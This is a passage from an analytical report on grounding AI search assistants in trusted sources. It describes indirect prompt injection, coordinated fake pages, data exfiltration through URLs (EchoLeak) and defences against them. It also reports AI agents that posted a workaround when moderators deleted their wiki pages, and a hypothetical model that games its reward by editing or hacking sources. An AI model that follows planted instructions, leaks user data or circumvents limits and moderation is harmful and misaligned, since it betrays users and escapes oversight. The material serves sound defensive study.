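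The model first classifies the user's message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK can answer. For a question, the software finds passages with a similar meaning and then re-ranks them, giving more weight to some types of document. The model must base its answer on those passages and cite them. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer and directs the user to the nearest guidance. The team prefers no answer to a misleading one. Separate checks screen the question before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it.

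*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports results from two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app. Subject experts and automated tools judged accuracy, which rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question.

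GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gave, then about 79% of in-scope questions received a fully accurate answer, 9% received a wrong or incomplete one, and 12% received none. The 9% is not directly comparable with the formula's share of wrong answers, because it includes answers that are correct but incomplete.

These results don't measure how much the restriction itself contributed. Every version of GOV.UK Chat used GOV.UK, so the rise in accuracy came from better models, search and prompts. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no figures for those assistants.

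The CitizenQuery questions could support an independent comparison, but they have a serious flaw. Every question came from a GOV.UK page, so a system limited to GOV.UK would have complete coverage. The test would measure the benefit of the restriction but not its main drawback, which is that GOV.UK does not answer some questions people really ask. A fair version would add questions of that kind.

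Soon after the launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle tested GOV.UK Chat. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, he asked whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot answered that he would stay eligible because the scheme has no upper income limit. In fact, parents lose eligibility above £100,000. When he asked about selling two MacBooks for £1,300, it answered that the tax depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax, which does not apply to a MacBook.

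The childcare answer's conclusion could have been right for Neidle's question, but its reason, that there was no limit, was false. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* explains that the limit applies to expected adjusted net income above £100,000, which salary alone does not determine. Someone with exactly £100,000 and no other income would still qualify. But a parent who believed there was no limit might accept a further rise or a bonus and lose the benefit.

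A better reply would have stated the limit and asked about other income. GOV.UK Chat can ask clarifying questions, a feature the team added after the first pilot. Models in general have difficulty detecting when a clarifying question is needed. In tests by Xie and colleagues, models with search identified only 22% of the questions that left out essential information. Restricting the sources does not help, because the missing fact is about the user.

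Official branding can make such errors more harmful. When the Government Digital Service tested its early prototype in 2023, some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted GOV.UK. The app now links to the pages it used and warns users to check its answers. But someone who gets a clear answer from the government has little reason to follow the link, and someone who has never heard of the £100,000 limit would not know to look for it.

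### Errors inside trusted sources

An official page can be wrong or no longer apply, as recent examples from the US government's assistant, America.gov, show. The White House launched it on 29 September 2026 and promised that it would answer only from official government sources. It uses Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and about 29,000 government websites. Dr Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

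One concerned the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. In December 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending it for every newborn. A federal judge paused that change in March 2026, restoring the earlier recommendation, and the government appealed. Gounder asked about the vaccine in three ways, and each time America.gov told her to prefer the December fact sheets and did not mention the court order.

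When Gounder asked America.gov how it chose between pages, it replied that it prioritised the agency responsible for a programme and then the most recent official source. Those rules work when agencies replace old guidance with new, but here the newest page described a policy that the court had suspended. The rules needed to identify which guidance was in force, which cannot be determined from a publication date.

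An older document caused a different error. America.gov answered that most Medicare drug plans cap insulin at $35 a month and advised users to look for "participating plans". That wording described a voluntary pilot, begun in 2021, that about 38% of plans joined. A 2022 law extended the cap to all Medicare drug plans, so someone relying on this answer might have changed plans unnecessarily.

Official pages can also contradict each other. Since November 2025, one CDC page has said that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, while other CDC pages still say that studies have found no link. America.gov quoted both and said that it could not verify a single federal conclusion. This answer described the CDC website accurately but was a poor one for a parent, because the research does not support a link. A system that gives every official page equal authority cannot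 distinguish pages revised because of new research from pages revised for political reasons.

The test was too small and selective to give an error rate. Gounder chose several subjects because they were disputed, and America.gov did well on others. It advised a user with chest pain and a numb arm to call 911, gave the Poison Control number first when asked about a toddler who had swallowed pills, and answered that raw milk is not healthier than pasteurised milk.

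Scientific journals can also publish unreliable work. In May 2020, the *Lancet* published a study that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among Covid-19 patients. It retracted the paper about two weeks later, after the company that supplied the data refused to let independent reviewers see all of it. By then the World Health Organization had paused a trial of the drug. An allowlist that includes the journal also permits the retracted paper, and an extract from the middle of the paper may carry no warning. PubMed marks retracted papers, so the harness can check for that mark before passing a paper to the model.

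Encyclopedias that anyone can edit have a different weakness, which is that anyone can add a false claim. In 2005, an anonymous editor added to Wikipedia the false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been suspected of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations, and it stayed there for about four months. Editors usually correct popular articles much sooner, but a system that saves a copy of a page can keep an error long after they have removed it. Comparing a passage with an older version can reveal a recent, unsupported addition.

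Strangers can sometimes publish on official domains. In 2023, scammers uploaded advertisements for hacking services to the websites of US state governments and universities. Allowlisting the whole domain would have let those files through. Allowlisting only particular sections of a site reduces this risk if the operator knows which sections accept uploads.

### The case for narrow lists and the case for broad ones

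A narrow list works best when one organisation has the authority to settle the question. For example, the body that registers UK companies publishes the registration fee, and searching other pages would mainly add chances to find an old figure. People can inspect a short list and recheck it when rules change. A short list also gives the model fewer bad pages to choose from, which matters because the models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested could identify weak sources but still used them.

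A source that is authoritative on one subject rarely covers everything a person asks about in a conversation. Someone asking about childcare may also want to know how other parents time a bonus, or whether a nearby nursery has places, and GOV.UK may not cover either. Official guidance is also spread across several sites, because the Scottish and Welsh governments publish their own on matters they control. A model restricted to GOV.UK could give a parent in Glasgow the rules for England.

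For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading general-purpose chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current. These chatbots were not restricted to a list of trusted sources, so removing such a restriction would not be enough to prevent either error.

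Broad lists help most when official sources are incomplete or in dispute. News reports of the March ruling would have shown that the CDC's December guidance on hepatitis B was suspended. When a government is a party to a dispute, a list of its own pages also leaves out much of the other side's argument. The American Academy of Pediatrics, one of the groups that brought the case, is not a government body, so its reasons for objecting would appear in official sources only if an agency or court repeated them.

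Official records can still contradict the people who publish them. On its first day, the America.gov chatbot said that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election, which President Trump falsely claims to have won. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, in The Straits Times, reports that by the next day the chatbot was answering the same question by saying that it did not comment on past elections. It continued to contradict Trump about inflation. Nobody outside the project knows whether the administration caused the change. Either way, the records still existed after the answer disappeared, so publishing the list of permitted sources would not have told users what the chatbot would decline to discuss.

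Adding more sites can make a false claim seem widely supported, because many pages copy each other. The AI search engines that Zhang and colleagues studied could draw on the whole web, and their sources were no more credible overall than those of conventional search engines. A broad list therefore needs a way to give some sources more weight than others, which leads to designs between the two extremes.

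### Tiers, labelled fallback and corroboration

Tiered lists rank the permitted sources. GOV.UK Chat does this within a single website by giving some document types more weight. A medical service could rank the current drug label above a clinical guideline, and the guideline above a single study. Developers have to rank documents by whether they are still in force before ranking them by date, or the system will repeat America.gov's mistake over hepatitis B.

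Labelled fallback uses the trusted list first and searches more widely only when the list has no answer. The interface then tells the user that the answer came from outside the list. In the invented example, suppose that the list answers 70% of questions with a 4% error rate, and that the open web answers another 25% with a 12% error rate. For the last 5%, the model abstains 80% of the time and its guesses are wrong half the time. The share of wrong answers is

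0.70 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6.3%

Wrong answers are almost as rare as under the strict restriction with frequent abstention (5.8%), while unanswered questions fall from 24% to 4%. The result depends heavily on the open web's error rate for questions the list could not answer. If that rate were 30% instead of 12%, the total error rate would be 10.8%. An operator should measure this rate separately, because the pages on questions that official sites don't cover may well be worse than average.

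Like abstention, fallback to a wider search requires the system to recognise that the trusted sources don't contain an answer. A model that guesses from memory instead may never start that search. When the system does fall back, a label such as "No official guidance found; this answer comes from a charity's website" gives the user more information than a small icon and warns them before they read the answer.

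*Know Where to Go* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system in which the model proposes suitable websites for each question instead of using a fixed list. Software searches those sites, a checking model looks for passages that answer the question, and the system replaces sites that fail. The design was a response to unreliable recall of web addresses. When the Alpaca model wrote full addresses for 100 sample queries, only 39.25% of them worked. Restricting it to home page addresses raised that to 71.07%.

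If the checking model classifies a passage as answering the question, the passage's score is 1 plus the probability the model assigns to "yes"; if not, the score is 1 minus the probability it assigns to "no". A confident yes might score 1.9 and a confident no 0.1, and the system keeps passages above a threshold. The score measures only whether a passage addresses the question, so a fluent page with an outdated fee would score as highly as the current one. The approach could choose sources for subjects that a fixed list does not cover, but an operator would still need to check their reliability separately.

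A corroboration rule requires the model to find a second source before it states a claim. If two sources each had a 4% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.16% of the time. Real sources are rarely that independent. For the hepatitis B vaccine, America.gov could cite fact sheets from both the CDC and its parent department, but these agreed because they reported the same decision, which the court had suspended. A useful second source would have come from outside the department, such as the court's order or a medical association's current schedule.

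Requiring two sources can also block correct answers. A company registration fee has one original source, and every other page that gives it is a copy. A copy adds no evidence, and out-of-date copies might lead the model to abstain. Corroboration is better reserved for claims that are disputed, have recently changed or could cause serious harm, while a fee or a deadline needs only the current page from the body that sets it.

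## Guarding against hostile results and leaking queries

A corroboration rule works only if the sources have not coordinated. Someone who wants a model to recommend a product can publish several pages that support one another, and the model may count them as independent evidence. Operators have to guard against this manipulation and against leaks, because every query gives an outside company some information about the user's question.

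### False content and planted instructions

An attacker can put a false claim on a web page, such as that a clinic won an award, and hope that the model repeats it. The attacker can also include instructions for the model, perhaps in text that a human visitor cannot see. This second method, called indirect prompt injection, is meant to make the model do something the user did not ask for, such as recommending the clinic or adding the user's email address to a link.

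Planted instructions can work because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved page in the same context, and any part of that context can influence what it writes next. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, compare this with ordinary computers, which can mark part of their memory as data and refuse to run it as code, a barrier that language models lack.

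Telling a model to ignore every instruction it finds would make it less useful, since people often search for instructions. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake project page with a guide whose commands install malware. The page contains no message to the model, so a filter that looks for such messages would miss it.

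### The SafeSearch tests

Bad pages reach models even when nobody has targeted the models. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked 8,933 highly ranked search results and found that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms and similar low-quality sites. They also asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 health questions with and without search. Searching reversed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

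To test models under controlled conditions, the team created 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks. Every case has an ordinary question, an unwanted outcome, a fake page designed to produce that outcome, and a checklist for recognising that outcome in the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini designed the cases, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the pages and graded the answers. Human reviewers agreed with the grading more than 95% of the time. The team kept a case only if Qwen3-8B produced the unwanted outcome with the fake page and avoided it without the page.

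During a test, software added the fake page to the end of a list of five real results. Any later searches returned only real results, so the model had a chance to discover the problem. The team tested 17 models in up to three arrangements. In the simplest, software searched for the user's exact words and gave the model the results. In the second, the model could make up to three searches of its own. The third was a "deep research" program that split the question into parts, searched, reviewed what it had found and searched again.

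The table shows how often the fake page succeeded in the simplest arrangement.

| Risk | What the fake page tries to do | Average success across 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Make the model repeat a false claim | 72.9% |
| Advertising | Make it promote a product | 65.3% |
| Bias | Make it express a prejudiced view | 62.3% |
| Harmful output | Make it give dangerous advice or content | 58.8% |
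| Indirect prompt injection | Make it follow planted instructions | 55.3% |
| All five | | 63.1% |

The average fell to 49.3% when the models chose their own searches. The differences between models were much larger. GPT-4.1-mini failed 90.5% of the tests in the simplest arrangement, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 4.6% when it chose its own searches. Models that reason before answering generally did better.

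The arrangement had a much larger effect on planted instructions than on false claims. With GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 88.9% in the simplest arrangement to 9.4% in the deep research program, while the rate for false claims fell only from 96.7% to 77.2%. A system can therefore become good at resisting planted instructions and still be misled by most of the false pages it reads.

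Users would have had trouble noticing the failures. When models chose their own searches, a grader rated how helpful their answers seemed, without judging whether they were true. The answers scored 92.2 out of 100 with the fake page and 91.4 without it.

These percentages are better suited to comparing systems than to estimating how often search tools mislead people in everyday use. Every test included a fake page, and the team had already discarded the cases that did not fool Qwen3-8B. When it selected cases that fooled the stronger GPT-5-mini instead, attack success rates rose.

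### Searching less and searching more

A simple formula separates the ways to reduce the risk from hostile pages:

share of questions that go wrong = s × e × v

Here, s is the share of questions on which the model searches, e is the share of those searches that return a hostile page, and v is how often such a page misleads the model. SafeSearch sets e to 1. Restricting the sources should lower e, and training the model to judge pages better should lower v.

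AdaSearch, which trains a model to recognize when it can answer from memory, makes the model search less often. Lin and colleagues tested it on SafeSearch's harmful-output cases, using a Qwen model with three billion weights and placing the hostile page first in the results. The attack succeeded in 91.7% of cases against the Search-R1 version, which searched 97% of the time, and in 76.7% against the AdaSearch version, which searched 80% of the time.

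Dividing each success rate by the share of cases in which the model searched gives about 95% for Search-R1 and 96% for AdaSearch. This assumes that the models gave no harmful answers without searching. AdaSearch thus reduced the model's exposure to hostile pages but did not make it better at resisting them. The method gives the least protection on questions about recent events, because these still need a search.

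Dong and colleagues found that the opposite approach, making a model search more, could also work. When GPT-4.1-mini could choose how many searches to run, it failed about 74% of the tests whether its limit was three, six or nine, because it often stopped early. When the software made it use every search, the failure rate fell to 49.9% with three searches, 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine. The additional real pages gave it more evidence against the fake one.

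That benefit depends on the later results being free of hostile pages. An attacker who targets a subject may also have pages in the results for obvious follow-up questions, in which case more searches cost more and bring in more hostile pages. Returning more results from a single search can help for the same reason as searching again. In SafeSearch, the fake page succeeded more often when fewer real pages appeared beside it.

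### Planted evidence works better than hidden commands

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against an attacker who could place pages in the results for a question and its likely follow-ups. They used 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, consumer technology and law. Each model answered every question with clean results and with each of six forms of manipulation, which made 308 cases per model and 4,004 overall.

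The researchers replaced either the first result or the first three in a list of ten. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended the attacker's product or service. The table shows the average for all 13 models and the results for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest overall attack success rate.

| Manipulation | All models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text giving the model instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
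| Hidden text presenting false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |
| All six | 13.4% | 31.4% |

Gemini accepted hidden false facts about eight times as often as it followed hidden commands, even though both were hidden in the same places. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse instructions but not to question planted evidence. This would explain why hidden commands hardly ever worked, while fake sources that cited one another worked more than a third of the time.

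The team then varied the number of fake pages shown to Gemini. Repeating the same page had little effect. The success rate was 39% with one page, 55% with two different pages that appeared to agree, and 77% with three. The pages' position in the results made no significant difference. A corroboration rule that only counts sources would therefore help an attacker who can set up a few extra websites.

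Some models resisted nearly every attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the attacker's choice in none of its 264 manipulated cases, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in two. If the cases were independent, a result of zero would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1%. The real uncertainty is larger because each of the 44 questions appears six times.

The most resistant models used search in different ways. Claude often pointed out that some pages looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per case and seems to have relied more on what it already knew. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches but still accepted the attacker's choice in 9.1% of cases.

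Attacks that failed to secure the recommendation could still influence the answer. A grader scored each answer from 0, for the correct reference answer, to 1, for the attacker's claim. Among unsuccessful attacks in which the fake pages cited one another, 15% moved the score by at least 0.3 compared with clean search results. Asking a model to check its own answer is a weak remedy. On consumer technology questions, models gave their own successfully manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61, compared with 0.30 from an outside grader.

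GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fake pages, was tested on them and graded the answers, which might have favoured it. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdicts on a sample of the answers, and the main patterns remained when Claude rewrote the pages. The rates apply only when the attacker has already reached the top of the search results. They also cannot be compared directly with SafeSearch's higher rates, because Chen and colleagues tested newer models and did not select cases that had fooled a weaker model.

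A model that resists hostile results can also be too suspicious of legitimate ones. In a smaller test, the team asked which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly denied that OpenClaw or the add-ons were legitimate in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini gave useful answers in all ten, but when the results included three fake pages, it recommended an invented add-on every time and supplied the command to install it. An operator who measures only successful attacks would prefer Claude and miss the questions it failed to answer.

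### Harmful links beneath harmless answers

A safe answer can still cite an unsafe page. In *When Search Goes Wrong*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial search models from OpenAI and Google. They trained a model to write fairly ordinary-looking queries that led the search tools to harmful material already on the web, such as harassment or violent content.

Of 1,500 such queries, 80.5% produced a harmful answer, a harmful citation or both. The best of four older testing methods reached 11.6%, because these methods were designed to make a model write something harmful. In about three-quarters of the new method's successes, the answer was harmless and only the cited page was harmful. A safety filter that checks the answer without opening its links would miss all of these.

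The team revised its attack method to find failures, so the 80.5% figure does not describe ordinary use. It also counted a page as harmful if either of two automatic detectors flagged it, so some flagged pages may have been acceptable. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Ou and colleagues recommend checking both the address and the page before a model cites it. These checks delay the answer, and a detector strict enough to catch most harmful pages may also remove legitimate ones, such as news reports about violence.

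### Defensive prompts and page filters

A defensive prompt instructs the model to treat what it reads with caution. It requires little beyond the extra text, but its effectiveness varies. In SafeSearch, a warning about unreliable websites made little difference. Chen and colleagues used a longer prompt based on advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It instructed models to examine sources, compare them and look for planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

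Changing the harness, the software surrounding the model, also had different effects on different models. OpenClaw's standard harness reduced the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash from 20.1% to 12.9%. With Gemini 3 Flash, it raised the success rate of a single page posing as an institution by 31.8 percentage points. An operator therefore needs to test the model in the harness that users will have.

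A page filter uses a second model to remove suspicious results before the main model sees them. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for this, and the filter cut successful attacks by about half. It caught 44.2% of the fake pages, mostly because no one had tried to disguise them. A determined attacker would write less obvious pages. The filter also adds a model call and some delay to each search.

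GPT-4.1-mini could identify some fake pages when acting as the filter, but often relied on them when answering a question. Ahdritz and Kleiman found the same gap. Checking pages in a separate step can therefore help even when the same model performs both steps.

An allowlist would stop many of the attacks in Chen and colleagues' test, because their attacker could not publish on government sites, university sites or Wikipedia. It would not stop text that an outsider posts on a permitted site. The researchers also recommend tracking where each claim originated and checking whether seemingly separate sources depend on one another. These checks address false evidence directly, but the defender has to run them for every query, while an attacker can publish a few pages once and reuse them.

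*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that OpenAI uses to find new weaknesses in Atlas, a web browser whose agent can read pages and click on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI advises users to give the agent specific tasks, because a vague request such as "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hostile content to influence the agent. OpenAI says this can happen even with safeguards in place.

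### A query is a message

When the harness opens a page, the site's server also receives information, just as the search company does when it receives a query. The server gets the full web address, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly record these addresses. An address can include extra text after the page's name, so what looks like a request to read a page can also send private data out of the system.

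Exfiltration is private data leaving the system, for instance inside a query or a web address. An attacker can cause it by planting instructions for the model to build an address containing the user's data. It can also happen by accident, when a model puts private details in a query to get better results.

In an invented example, a lawyer uploads a confidential draft in which Halden Pumps agrees to buy Brightwater Robotics, and asks the model to check for unusual terms. The model's queries could reveal the deal even though no hostile page is involved.

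| What the model needs to know | Revealing query | Less revealing query |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a clause is normal | "Brightwater Robotics change of control clause Halden Pumps takeover" | "typical change of control clause supply agreement" |
| Whether Denmark must approve the purchase | "Halden Pumps Brightwater merger approval Denmark" | "Denmark merger notification turnover thresholds" |
| Whether Brightwater faces any lawsuits | "Brightwater Robotics lawsuits" | None sent outside; search a local copy of court records |

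The names don't improve the first two searches, because the answers are the same for any company. The third search cannot work without Brightwater's name. The query "Brightwater Robotics lawsuits" looks harmless alone, but it reveals more when the same law firm also searches for merger rules. A filter that examines one query at a time would not detect the connection.

A well-written query can make such leaks more likely, because it includes names, dates and other details from the conversation. When working with a confidential document, the model also has to judge which details are necessary for the search. The same applies to specialist databases, where a query about a rare disease and a small town might identify one patient.

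### Leaks through permitted sites

Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that came from an unreliable GitHub page in its search results. The code exposed his private key, a secret that gives access to digital money. An allowlist containing all of GitHub would have let the page through. Checking the outgoing query would not have helped either, because the key leaked when the developer ran the code.

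In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a different kind of leak, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an email with instructions that made Copilot put private data into an image address. When the user's browser displayed the answer, it would automatically request the image, sending the data as part of the address. Microsoft allowed images only from listed sites, but one of its own listed services could forward the request to an outside address. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said it knew of no affected customers.

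A domain name identifies only the first computer to receive a request, not where the data ends up. A permitted site may redirect the request, load content from another company, or host an attacker's account. Operators can fix this by stopping software from loading addresses that a model has written, removing relay services from the list of permitted sites, and checking every redirect. They also have to apply these rules to images and link previews, which can send requests without anyone clicking.

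### Checking addresses

A harness can refuse to open an address unless the user supplied it or a search returned it. This prevents a model that has read private data from sending it out by attaching it to a new address. It also prevents the model from opening a page by guessing its address or changing the page number in an existing one. Private data can still leak through search results, because an attacker can prepare many addresses in advance and learn something from which ones the model opens.

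OpenAI checks whether an exact address was already public. According to gend.co's *AI agent link safety*, a consultancy's summary of the method, OpenAI looks up the address in a web index that it builds separately from users' conversations. If the address is there, the agent can open it automatically. If not, the user may see a warning that the link could contain information from the conversation. An address containing a secret from a private conversation should not appear in the index, so this check catches leaks that a list of trusted domains would miss.

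New pages and personal links will fail the check even when harmless, and users who see frequent warnings may start clicking through them. A public address can still reveal a user's interests, for example when they open a page about a particular illness. The check also doesn't show whether the page is accurate or free of planted instructions.

If a model reads a cached copy of a page, the request doesn't reach the website, so an attacker who runs the site doesn't receive the URL or any data in it. The search provider still receives the request, and the cached copy may be out of date or hostile.

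### Screening queries

Query screening checks each search before it is sent. Simple software can look for account numbers, email addresses and names from a list of confidential projects. A second model can compare the query with the user's documents and suggest a more general version, such as the first two Halden searches without the companies' names. Screening this way adds delay and gives another system access to the private material, so an operator may want to run the screen on its own computers.

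OpenAI uses a safeguard called Safe Url to detect when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the request and prompts the agent to find another way. It also covers searches made by Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long reports. Users can refuse permission when a leak is obvious, but they will not always know what a search provider could infer from a harmless-looking query.

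A long research task also gives a screen many chances to fail. If the screen catches 90% of revealing queries and its mistakes are independent, a task with ten such queries has about a 65% chance of leaking at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). It is safer to use the screen as a backup to a stronger restriction than to rely on it alone.

### Separating public search from private data

The strongest protection against leaking a document through a search is to keep the document away from the model that writes the queries. In the Halden case, one session could research standard contract terms and Danish merger rules without access to the draft. A second session, with no web search, page fetching or other way to send data out, could then compare the draft with the findings. If a planted instruction reached the second session, it could distort the comparison but not leak the draft.

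Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents an outsider from stealing the data through text the model reads. Separating the sessions removes a different one from each, since the first has no private data and the second cannot send information out.

Separating the sessions also makes some tasks harder. The lawyer has to write a general question for the first session, and may not know what to ask until the model has read the draft. In the second session, the model cannot look up a new point it finds in the contract. If it sends a question back to the public session, that question could also leak information, so a person or a strict screen has to approve it. The lawyer can also defeat the separation by typing the companies' names into the public session.

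The Atlas browser offers a milder version of the same protection. Fortune reports that it has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's passwords. The agent can read public pages, but a hostile page cannot use it to reach the user's email account. The agent is less useful for tasks that need that account, and anything private in the user's request is still exposed.

### Tracking where data came from

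Kim and colleagues propose Prompt Flow Integrity for tasks that need both public pages and private tools. The design tracks untrusted data and limits what that data can influence. It splits the work between a trusted agent, which receives the user's request and can use private tools, and an untrusted agent, which reads web pages and has few or no permissions.

Suppose a user asks the system to find a conference and email its date to a colleague. The trusted agent runs the search but receives a label, such as `#DATA1`, instead of the page's text. It asks the untrusted agent to read the page and find the date. The software gives the date another label, which the trusted agent can place in the email without seeing the date itself. Before the email goes out, the software replaces the label with the date, shows the user the date's source and asks for approval.

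A planted instruction on the conference page can influence only the untrusted agent, which cannot send email. If the trusted agent needs to follow instructions from a page, as with the installation guide, the user must approve that as well. The software raises these alerts by tracking the labels, so it does not depend on a model detecting suspicious content.

Kim and colleagues tested the design with four models from 2024 on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with planted attacks, and on tasks using computer files. Attacks affected 39% to 100% of the tasks without the protection, depending on the model and the test, and none succeeded with it. But the team counted an attack as stopped whenever the system warned the user, so this result holds only if users refuse every dangerous request.

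The protection made the system slower and less capable. In the main AgentDojo comparison, the ordinary agent completed 81.4% of the tasks, but it completed only 12.4% without a successful attack. The protected system completed 61.9% safely. About three-quarters of the tasks it lost failed because the models mishandled the labels. The average time per task rose from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds, and the cost rose by 88%.

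Users saw an average of 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 when a system asked for approval before every tool call. Search tools face a further difficulty because the design treats the final answer as a protected action, so any answer containing text from an untrusted page triggers an alert. Users can avoid repeated alerts by marking a source as trusted, but its text, including any false claims or planted instructions, then reaches the trusted agent directly.

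## Keeping a search tool from becoming an agent

A search tool can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. A model trying to answer an ordinary question may send a request its operator never intended, such as one that edits a page or opens a file closed to the public. OpenAI discussed this risk in 2021, when it gave WebGPT access to the live web.

### The argument over WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues gave the example of a model that could fill in web forms. It might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had ever done this, reinforcement learning would probably reward the behavior once the model happened to try it.

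The team considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low. Its browser had no command for filling in forms, and the model seemed far from capable of getting around that limit. But the team wrote that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities, even during training.

OpenAI conceded in its announcement that following a link can have side effects. Critics pointed out that on some badly built sites, an ordinary link can delete a file. They worried less about GPT-3 than about the training method, because reinforcement learning on the live web rewards whatever actions lead to a good score, including some that can't be undone.

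Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, replied to a broader form of this worry in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so only heavy restrictions would make a meaningful difference to safety, and he thought the burden on researchers would be too great to justify them. He preferred careful risk assessment and monitoring, and expected early work with connected models to expose problems while the stakes were low. He drew a clear line at training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

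In an interview for science writer Chris Patrick's *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton extended the Wikipedia example by imagining a far more capable "GPT-10" that edited Wikipedia to support a wrong answer. If its users stopped it from doing that, it might break into Wikipedia's servers instead.

OpenAI's judgment of WebGPT seems to have been right, but it depended on a weak model and a narrow browser. By 2026, OpenAI's agents were using DseWiki, a public German wiki, as a message board, according to Fortune (2026). When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, so the researchers who found it inferred that employees had shut the agents down. The agents were writing to one another, not faking a source for a user, but they had the kind of write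 access that WebGPT's designers had withheld.

### What turns looking up into acting

The first condition is a reward that depends only on the answer, as in Search-R1's training, where only a correct answer earns a point. Suppose the permitted sources don't contain the answer, and an unauthorised workaround would find it 40% of the time. Abstaining earns 0, while the workaround earns 0.4 on average. A penalty P changes this only when the training system detects the workaround, which it does with probability d:

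average reward for the workaround = 0.4 − d × P

If the developer detects 80% of workarounds, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the gain from using them. If the developer detects only 10%, the penalty has to be 4. A rule against workarounds therefore has little effect on training unless the developer can usually detect them.

More steps give the model more chances to do something unintended. A model that searches in a loop can read a login page's refusal and try something else, whereas a system that runs one fixed search stops there. If each action independently had a 0.1% chance of an unintended effect, the chance of at least one such effect would be about 0.3% over three actions and 9.5% over a hundred. Search training can increase the number of steps, as it did with SARL.

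Many web addresses contain instructions for a program on the server, so it matters whether a model can write its own addresses. Unlike WebGPT, a model that can do this can request unlinked pages and change the parameters to see how the server responds. This ability is often useful, and GeneGPT needed it to query the NCBI databases, but it also lets a model experiment with any public data service it can reach.

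When a model sends credentials, such as a password or access key, with a request, the server treats the request as the account holder's. The model can then read private records and, if the account allows it, change them. The model may find credentials that the operator didn't supply, because people sometimes leave working keys in public code and web pages.

Giving a model other tools can remove the limits that a search tool places on it. If the model can run programs in a sandbox with open internet access, those programs can send any type of request, including thousands in a row. An email tool or an editable page lets it write as well as read. The operator may still call the product a search assistant, even though the model can now do more than search.

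### How search training affects refusals

Training a model to search can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents*, measured this effect and proposed a training method, also called SafeSearch, to counter it. The method is unrelated to Dong and colleagues' test of the same name.

The harmful requests came from three sets: 919 from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), 313 from StrongREJECT and 500 from WildTeaming, in which the requests are disguised, for example through role-play. Another model classified each response as harmful or not. The models being tested could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question. The table shows the share of Qwen-2.5-7B's responses that were harmful and, for comparison, its accuracy on HotpotQA.

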